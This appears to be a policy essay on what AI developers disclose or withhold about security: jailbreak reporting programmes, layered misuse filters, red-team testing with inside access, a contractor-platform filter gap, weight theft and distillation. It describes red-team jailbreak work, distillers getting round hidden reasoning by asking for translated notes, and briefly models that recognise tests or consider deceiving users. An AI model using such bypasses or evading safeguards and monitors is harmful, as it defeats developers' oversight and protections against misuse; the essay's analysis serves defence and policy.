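The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND studied a private stockpile, whose owners have every reason to collect flaws that other people are unlikely to find, and it could count a rediscovery only when it became public. Herr and his co-authors studied flaws reported to the makers of very popular programs, whose code many researchers search, often with the same tools. A government that hoards exploits might therefore expect roughly the lower rate, while a company with a popular product should expect the higher one.

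The gap grows over time. If the rates stay constant, after five years other people will have found about 25% of the flaws at 5.7% a year and 67% at 20% a year. Rescorla's condition for disclosure could fail at the lower rate and hold at the higher one.

### AI systems that look for flaws

All of these figures come from a time when people did most of the searching. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, longer than either study of that system lasted. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that the model turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship had produced two. The company gave access to about 50 organisations, mostly makers of important software, so they could repair their products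 first.

Anthropic didn't say how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Without that figure, as Schneier on Security points out, outsiders can't judge how much skilled human checking the model still needs. The 50 organisations mainly make the widely used software that the model handles best. An attacker who understands hospital equipment or industrial controls might use such a model to find flaws that neither Anthropic nor its partners would recognise.

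The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published findings with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This suggests that Anthropic's partners had only a short head start, but it doesn't give a rediscovery rate, because Aisle knew what Anthropic had found. According to a Hacker News comment that apparently quotes OpenAI, OpenAI's own tool independently identified code behind four of six flaws in dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. Six flaws in one program are too few to generalise from, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 studies using AI models to search for flaws.

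Still, rediscovery has almost certainly become more common. Rescorla assumed that different researchers look in different places, but thousands of people can now run the same model on the same code. Keeping quiet about a flaw therefore protects users for less time. An AI agent can also compare a program before and after a patch, which probably leaves users much less time than the 16 days that Arora and his co-authors measured.

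Defenders can use the same models, but someone still has to check each report, write a patch and get users to install it. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) judges that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. When attackers find flaws faster than defenders repair them, it is risky both to delay publication for long and to publish a flaw before its patch is ready.

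### Flaws that a patch can't fix

Flaws in AI models may be harder to repair than flaws in software. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe raised this problem in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a reply to AI researchers who had borrowed the case for publication from computer security. They argued that whether publication helps defenders depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to spread the fix to everyone who needs it.

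Software often does well on the last two points, because a company can write a patch and send it to its customers. Many harms from AI have no equivalent fix. If a published method makes it easy to imitate someone's voice, for example, the weakness is people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which no company can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers can't assume that disclosure favours defence, and should also learn from other fields that handle dangerous knowledge.

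Their argument is strongest for research that gives people new abilities. It applies less well to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can change a filter for every user at once. Users don't have to install anything, and attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer. The slow patching that made Rescorla doubt the value of disclosure is therefore much less of a problem for these models. It remains a serious problem for models with published weights, because the developer can't recall the copies.

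Companies and researchers disagree about how easily a developer can fix a jailbreak. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

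But blocking one jailbreak may leave many others. One study combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide variety of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. This resembles Anderson's system with a million rare flaws, where removing one barely slows an attacker. If the jailbreaks work for similar reasons, though, a single fix might block many of them.

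Similar flaws can help attackers too. Anderson's example is the security hardware that banks used to protect cash card PINs. For some 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid it any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the hardware lost most of its value as protection.

A developer needs to know whether it can repair the whole class of flaw or only the example in the report. If it can repair the whole class, it can let the finder publish soon after the repair. If it can repair only the example, publishing the exact wording of a jailbreak helps attackers find similar jailbreaks, so the finder should withhold the wording for longer. The finder can still report that the safeguard failed and on what kind of request.

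### Nowhere to report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that people who find a dangerous jailbreak often have no safe way to tell the developer. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. Both companies ran programmes that paid for reports of jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade the report by rules the researcher couldn't see. Anthropic's terms forbade participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without its express consent.

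The agreements may also stop someone who finds a flaw from warning other companies. A universal jailbreak sometimes works on several developers' models, but it isn't clear whether these terms allow a person who reports it to one developer to tell the others.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) left jailbreaks out of their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Google pointed users to the feedback buttons in its product, which have no place to describe a jailbreak method.

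Both authors have a stake in this, since they find jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. But the companies' own terms support much of what they say. A non-disclosure agreement with no end date goes well beyond what security requires, because a jailbreak that no longer works on any model is of little use to an attacker. The public may still learn from it how long the safeguard was broken.

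Anthropic has shown that it can run a more open programme. In June or July 2026, it set up a separate channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking, after an alleged jailbreak of this kind led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anyone can report without signing an agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure, since the risk from biological weapons is hardly less serious.

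They want developers to publish their grading rules and accept reports all year round. They also want agreements to let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and alert governments and other developers at any time. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, that would grade reports, warn every affected developer and publish figures on repair times. CERT/CC has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, though developers don't have to respond.

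Researchers also face legal risk, because testing a model for harmful answers can break the developer's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, makes this a central point and calls for "safe harbours", promises by developers not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. The paper also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Its proposed programmes would cover a wide range of flaws, including some unrelated to security in the usual sense.

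A developer gives up very little secrecy by offering a safe harbour, because it doesn't have to reveal how its safeguards work. Criminals ignore terms of use anyway, and in the extended version of Anderson's model, legal threats reduce the hours that outside defenders work and leave attackers' hours unchanged. A company that withholds technical details for security has more reason to offer a safe harbour, since the researchers it still allows to test its models already have less information.

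### The cryptography findings of 2026

In late 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do with flaws in cryptographic systems they hadn't made and couldn't repair. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack that outside cryptographers had reviewed, along with three papers supporting the security of some related systems.

Publishing the attack carried little immediate risk, because the attack is far too slow to break NIST's current standards. It also gave cryptographers early warning, so designers can leave a wider safety margin in case someone improves the attack.

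That same week, US security agencies announced the discoveries about cryptography already in use, but nobody published the methods. The agencies urged organisations to speed up their move to newer encryption. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers.

The 90-day deadline common for software flaws would make little sense for such a discovery. Banks, governments and equipment makers need years to replace the encryption in all their systems. Publishing a practical attack would expose most of them long before they could finish, so Rescorla's C_pub would be very large.

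Keeping a weakness secret has also become less reliable, since another company's model might find it next month. Announcing that a weakness exists, without revealing the method, gives organisations a reason to hurry. But attackers also learn that there is something to find, and without the method, outside cryptographers cannot check whether the agencies have judged the danger correctly.

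## Which details help people misuse a model?

Developers use several safeguards to keep a model from answering dangerous requests. Keeping a detail about these safeguards secret protects the public only if the detail would help someone get past them.

### The layers around a deployed model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a report describing the usual layers of protection against misuse. Before training, a developer can remove material on weapons from the data so that the model never learns it. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in service, separate filters check users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Some filters, called probes, monitor the model's internal calculations instead and can catch a problem when the text looks harmless. Staff may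 review what the filters flag. The developer can also check who its users are, give vetted scientists more freedom and ban people who repeatedly make forbidden requests.

The Forum also publishes these layers' weaknesses. A model can piece dangerous knowledge together from harmless sources, so filtering the training data isn't enough. Someone who can retrain a model sometimes needs only a few dozen harmful examples to undo its refusals. The Forum wants companies to share enough for others to defend themselves "without creating roadmaps for malicious actors", but each company has to decide for itself which details it can safely share.

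OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows where one company drew the line on what to disclose. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability the company calls "Critical". With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI explains that a fast filter picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower model then reads them and blocks high-risk answers. In some high-risk uses, a probe can pause an answer partway through while another check determines whether it is harmful. Accounts that look risky get stricter refusals.

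OpenAI also reported that, in one test without its filters, Astra refused 98.2% of attacks that sought the most serious biological help and 91.5% of those that sought help with hacking. OpenAI even names a product interface where its monitor for misaligned behaviour doesn't run.

The published document summarises a longer internal report, which OpenAI withholds partly because attackers could use the details. The company mentions thresholds for acting against an account but doesn't state them. It also tests its safeguards using three scenarios of how someone might make a biological or chemical weapon. It showed these to selected outside experts but didn't publish them.

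### Ranking the details

The table runs from the details that help a misuser least to those that help most.

| Detail | What a misuser gains from it | Can a misuser find it out anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| That a layer exists | Almost nothing | Usually, with a few questions |
| Its general design | Some idea of where to look | Often, because developers publish much of it |
| Its thresholds, exact rules and training data | Fewer wasted attempts and fewer alarms | Slowly, by trial and error |
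| Gaps that nobody has repaired | A way in, until the repair | Sometimes, with skill and patience |
| Hazardous test content | Dangerous knowledge, with or without the model | Only with real expertise |
| The weights | The model without its safeguards | Only if the developer publishes them or loses them |

Hiding a safeguard's existence can be a mistake, because people who know that a company monitors accounts and bans misusers may not try to misuse its model.

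Publishing the general design of safeguards hasn't stopped them from improving. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes recent progress partly to OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a way of training models to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters. Both companies have described them publicly.

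Thresholds, exact rules and training data are more useful to an attacker because someone who knows them can work out which attempts are likely to work, make fewer of them, and so be less likely to set off an alarm.

Knowing where a safeguard fails helps a misuser even more, but a developer can usually report how often it fails without revealing where. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. A misuser can learn from that figure that about one in six of those requests got through, but not which ones, and some of the answers may have been harmless.

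Naming the model with the weakest safeguards also reveals a gap that people could exploit. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how UK AISI's testers got a chatbot to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home. The New York Times agreed not to name the chatbot, and UK AISI leaves out names when it compares how well companies' safeguards hold. Misusers can't read in a newspaper which model to try, but anyone with accounts on several chatbots can compare them. Customers and critics also don't know which developer to press for improvements.

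Hazardous test content is riskier to publish than most gaps in a model's safeguards because no fix can make it safe. A test of biological ability may include questions and answers that would help someone make a weapon even without AI, and UK AISI doesn't disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. Even harmless test questions lose their value if they leak into a later model's training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this happened to some of Anthropic's evaluations.

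The other details about safeguards help people get past them, but someone with the model's weights can remove the safeguards instead. UK AISI explains that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can leave out the filters. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore gains almost nothing by hiding its filters' thresholds from people who run their own copies. Cleaning the training data might offer more lasting protection. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this worked well in biological models with published weights, but that retraining might undo it.

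### Testers with inside information

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test safeguards under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what they had shown these testers and what difference it made.

From May 2025, UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers received:

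- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with some of their refusals removed
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the reasoning traces of the models that monitor conversations
- tests with parts of the defence, including account bans, switched off

The testers' search for universal jailbreaks led to more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing. OpenAI judged that the access made testing more efficient and exposed failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach.

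Anthropic gave the British and American testers its safeguard designs, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, including specific forbidden requests. They could also see the scores its filters gave each attempt. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the documents helped testers choose promising targets instead of "searching blindly", and that the live scores helped them refine their attacks. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that weakness.

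UK AISI also called this depth of access necessary for the work. But neither company says how much longer the same testers would have needed without it. Their accounts don't separate the effect of information from the effect of the testers' other advantages. A leaked document could give an attacker OpenAI's internal rules, but it couldn't switch off account bans or supply a model without refusals. A company could measure how much the document alone helps by giving it to one of two equally skilled teams, letting both attack the ordinary product, and comparing their times. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports such a trial.

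CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent was closer to an ordinary attack, and its experts found a serious weakness with much less inside help than UK AISI had. Early access helped CAISI understand how the product was built, but it then attacked the released version, and OpenAI doesn't mention giving it any internal documents. CAISI found two flaws that at first seemed harmless because other protections blocked them. It later found a way around these protections, which succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

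When OpenAI tested Astra in 2026, its own testers could read the model's reasoning traces and the company's internal safeguard rules, which OpenAI calls a "significant advantage". These testers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks on software, and OpenAI added further protections. Four outside companies had less access, but they could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI says even this let them probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary customers could, but none of them found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

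Inside knowledge alone may not explain the difference. OpenAI also ran a very large automated search. One part used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. For the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 such hours. Also, the outside companies' jailbreaks counted only if the model still performed well after the attack.

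These accounts support both secrecy and scrutiny. Developers have a reason not to publish internal rules and filter scores, because if these help friendly testers, they would help attackers too. But a developer that shows them to no outside testers gets weaker tests and may leave vulnerabilities for attackers to find.

Testers also need continued access to check whether fixes work. In 2026, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

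### What attackers learn by asking

In its trends report, UK AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. Its experts jailbroke the older one in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer one took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

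The effort needed to break a model depends heavily on the subject of the request. Xander Davies leads UK AISI's red team, which attacks systems to test them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests but about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. The time also varies between companies, and some of the latest models take around 30 minutes while others take around five hours.

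These times are for experts, and UK AISI has had inside information in some of its tests, so a novice working alone would need far longer. But if a public trick works in 10 minutes, hiding the filter's thresholds adds almost no protection. Secrecy helps more on the best-defended subjects, where an attacker has to invent a new method.

Secrecy also doesn't seem to explain why the newer system took about 40 times as much effort to break. Davies attributes such gains to companies' investment in extra filters and training. More capable models aren't necessarily safer. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

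### Buying time

A defender of secrecy can accept all this and still argue that hiding details makes attacks take more time and resources. OpenAI's work with UK AISI supports this argument. By the end of their intensive testing in 2025, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. The testers could carry on because OpenAI had switched off account bans, but a real attacker would probably have lost the account.

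Suppose a company bans an account after its filter catches 10 jailbreak attempts, and an attacker needs 1,000 failed attempts to develop a jailbreak that works. The attacker will use up 100 accounts, and the company may well notice the pattern. If a leaked copy of the filter's rules cuts the number of failures to 100, the attacker needs only 10 accounts. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a secret may be worth keeping even if attackers could eventually work it out.

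UK AISI calls the time that strong safeguards can provide an "adaptation buffer". This is the period between when defenders see a dangerous ability coming and when malicious people can easily use it. During that time, for example, software makers can repair their products and governments can prepare.

A filter's details may stay secret for years, but that secrecy protects the public less once misusers can download an equally capable model with published weights and run it without the filter. In 2026 UK AISI found that two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

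### Eleven months without a filter

Developers pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, which helps train the models. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with filters against biological weapons. Until April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms its contractors used. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem.

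Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had used the platforms, producing around 133 million exchanges, and that most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone who wanted to make such a weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of them.

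After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from tests of the model's safety. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the safety tests chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

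Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5, since people read only 92 conversations. The company also admitted that it now thought it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about. In February, while the filters were still off for contractors, it had rated the risk from its models "very low". It corrected that rating to "low" in August.

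Anyone who wanted to misuse a model would have found it very useful to learn of the gap before April, because they would have known which job to apply for. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had abused their position by exploiting a separate flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without filters that blocked biological requests. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

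But Anthropic doesn't seem to have been keeping the filter gap secret in February. In its report that month, the company hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. If any of the 50,000 contractors asked about dangerous biology, they might have noticed the missing filter before the company did.

Once Anthropic had closed the gap in April, a description of it would have been little use against Anthropic. If Anthropic had published one then, outside critics would have learned up to four months sooner that the February rating was too favourable, though Anthropic needed some of that time to search the conversations. Other developers might have had the same gap, and Anthropic says it published partly to make them check. A private warning could have given them a few weeks to check before a public correction.

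The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the report because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. The praise was conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

Outsiders could have used a figure for the share of traffic to Anthropic's models that its filters covered much earlier. To calculate it, the company would have had to list every route people used to reach the models, and its staff might have noticed the contractors. Someone looking to misuse a model who read that the filters covered, say, 98% of traffic would still not have known where to find the other 2%.

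## Which details help someone steal or copy a model?

A thief who wants a model's weights has to break into the company or recruit someone who works there, and needs facts about its networks, buildings and people to do so. A rival developer who wants to build an equally good model needs to know how the company trained its own. The rival can hire away staff, study what the company publishes or put millions of questions to the model.

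### Five levels of protection against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
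| 3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their routine work | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority work | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A dishonest employee has far less money than a criminal group but already has access. At level 5, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most attacks.

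Developers rarely describe their security in these terms. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, says that no lab publicly states its security level and that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, which RAND's benchmark rules out at level 2 and above. Most companies in the 2025 transparency index described how they protect their weights, but readers can't tell from a list of measures which attackers those measures would stop.

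A company has a fair reason not to announce that it has reached only security level 2, because doing so would encourage criminals to try to steal its models. The requirements for each level are less sensitive. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, publicly sets out what an AI data centre would need to reach the highest level.

### What a thief can use

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways of getting at a company's secrets. Attackers can look for badly configured systems or forgotten copies of data, break in through a supplier, or bribe, blackmail or befriend an employee. A thief would therefore gain from knowing where copies of the weights are, which suppliers can reach them, which employees have access and what sets off an alarm. Outsiders seldom need those facts to be published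 to judge whether a model is dangerous.

Test results and risk arguments help a thief much less. A model's score on a biology test doesn't help anyone get into a data centre. It may show which model is most worth stealing, but the company's advertising shows that too. A risk argument helps a thief only if it relies on security and describes the defences in detail.

Hiding a system's layout can't make up for ordinary carelessness. The experts RAND consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, configuration mistakes and staff who fall for a trick.

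Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, roughly 200 by June 2026 according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors who reached the model that spring already worked on Anthropic's own contractor platforms, so its unannounced location gave little protection against them. They could use the model, which is less serious than having its weights, because Anthropic could still cut off their access.

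Outside researchers got into other parts of Anthropic later in the year. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that an AI agent run by researchers at Cathedral found a way into Anthropic's internal systems. The researchers reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and messages between staff. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of this activity before the researchers reported it, and that they hadn't reached source code or weights. A rival might still find the meeting notes and staff messages useful.

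### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the other kind of secret "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They include model designs, ways of cleaning training data, and methods for improving a model after its first stage of training. These insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call.

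A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model to give better answers. A company that had stolen this method before it was published could have made each of its own models much more useful, though it would still have needed chips, data and good engineers to train them.

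Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that obtained a full year of these improvements could reach the same performance with about a third of the compute. Most leaks would reveal only one method or part of a data recipe, so they would save less.

Some methods are worth much more to large developers than to small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A small laboratory would gain little from stealing it, and would also struggle to discover it because the benefit hardly shows in small experiments. Such a method may stay secret longer than usual, and keeping it secret mainly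 holds back other large companies and governments.

### What a compute figure gives away

Google argued in the transparency index that rivals could combine its training compute with other facts to work out its approach. The arithmetic supports part of this. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations in training, N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. C alone fixes only the product of N and D. A model with half as many weights and twice as much text needs the same compute. Someone who knows two of the three figures can estimate the third.

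On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Within hours people were using the figure as Google had feared. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov combined it with Anthropic's prices and assumptions about its hardware. Nesov had thought that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion weights at a time and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Nesov's new guess was 450 billion weights, with 60 pieces of text per weight instead of 120, which by the rule of thumb makes about 7 × 10^25 operations.

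This falls far short of what a rival would need to copy the model. Nesov had to change several assumptions at once to fit one new fact, and other combinations would have fitted too. A rival could learn the model's size from a correct answer, but not which methods made it so good for its size.

Rivals may also have learned from the figure that such models need less compute than they had supposed. A developer with fewer chips might now think it worth trying to build one. That is a real drawback of disclosure, though any developer that trains efficiently would eventually discover the same thing.

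Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to judge which models a law covered. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so people who overestimated Anthropic's compute would have expected it to cover more models than it did. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, although it expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. McCandlish said labs usually hide their compute figures for competitive reasons, and accepted that publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage.

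Published compute figures can also mislead, so developers should say what the figures include. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

The records of pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 gave outsiders a lot of information while giving away few secrets. OpenAI released results for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) used these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Rivals learned that something had changed and might look harder for the cause, but the numbers don't reveal what it was.

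Loss also doesn't reflect improvements made later in training. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. A rival couldn't learn from the loss figures how Anthropic achieved them.

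### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer trained it. In distillation, a developer sends one model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most leading American developers forbid customers to distill their models into competing ones.

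In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some requests had Claude write out its reasoning step by step. Others had it grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

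The reported numbers then grew. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers further campaigns, including one that involved the company's most capable class of models. Сизов's Ukrainian account of the report, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026), gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

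In a joint advisory that month, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of the same practice. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said it had made their models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

It is hard to tell how much the companies gained. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't show how much China's wider AI industry depends on distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and used its February complaint to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies' advisory makes the basic accusation more credible, but the agencies have an interest too, since they serve a government that wants to stay ahead of China.

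Even if every accusation is right, distillation gives developers little reason to withhold documents. The distillers used the model's answers, which Anthropic was selling, and a shorter system card wouldn't have stopped them. To stop distillation, developers have to detect coordinated accounts and make the answers less useful for training. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Developers do have reason to hide how such defences work, because the US agencies say that distillers check the quality of their data for signs of countermeasures.

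### Why developers hide reasoning traces

Distillation gives developers a reason to hide reasoning traces. A trace is better material for training another model than a final answer alone, because it also includes the steps that led to the answer. Anthropic normally shows users a summary of the trace instead, but distillers have found ways around this. One told the model that it was an expert translator and asked it to translate its earlier working notes into Japanese.

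Safety researchers want the same traces because a trace may show that a model recognised it was being tested, or considered deceiving the user before it gave a harmless answer. A summary can leave out this evidence, and the researcher cannot tell when it has. Full traces also helped OpenAI's own testers attack the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra.

Distillers collect millions of exchanges with a model, while a researcher can learn a lot from a few hundred. A simple limit on each account wouldn't separate them, though. The accounts in Anthropic's February complaint averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, about as many as a researcher might want for a modest study. To tell them apart, the developer has to know who the researcher is.

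Once it does, it can show that person full traces with little risk that its model will be copied. It could also publish some traces. Five hundred from safety tests would equal about 0.003% of the exchanges in the February complaint, too few for the threat of distillation to justify withholding them, though staff would first have to check them for dangerous instructions.

### Is slowing other developers a security reason?

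Developers can argue that even commercial secrets protect the public. If a careless company or a hostile government learns how to build a stronger model, it may release that model without safeguards or use it for surveillance and cyberattacks. Anthropic makes this argument about distilled models, which it expects to lack the originals' safeguards. Secrecy would then give everyone else more time to prepare.

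The case for withholding methods became stronger when Anthropic disclosed how little compute its models had needed. The forum user backslashN described a proposal called Plan A, under which developers could safely publish their methods because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If strong models need less compute, smaller clusters that nobody monitors might be enough to build them. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

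RAND takes no side on whether spreading general improvements in AI does more good than harm, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "highly contested." They are more worried about cheap techniques that could let a small team draw dangerous abilities out of a model anyone can download.

Secrets of this kind do leak, and the experts RAND consulted ranked human sources as the greatest threat, including employees who say too much at a conference or a party. Other developers also make the same discoveries independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivals would take 12 months on average to rediscover a method and 24 months to learn it through a leak. If the chance of each stays constant over time, the secret lasts eight months on average. Halving the rate of leaks extends that to only 9.6 months, and stopping leaks altogether extends it to 12. More security therefore adds little time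 when rediscovery is quick.

A defender of secrecy can reply that an eight-month delay would matter to people repairing software. It is longer than the four to seven months by which models with published weights recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability. But that gap reflects differences in chips, money and staff as well as secret methods, and any one method probably accounts for a small part of it.

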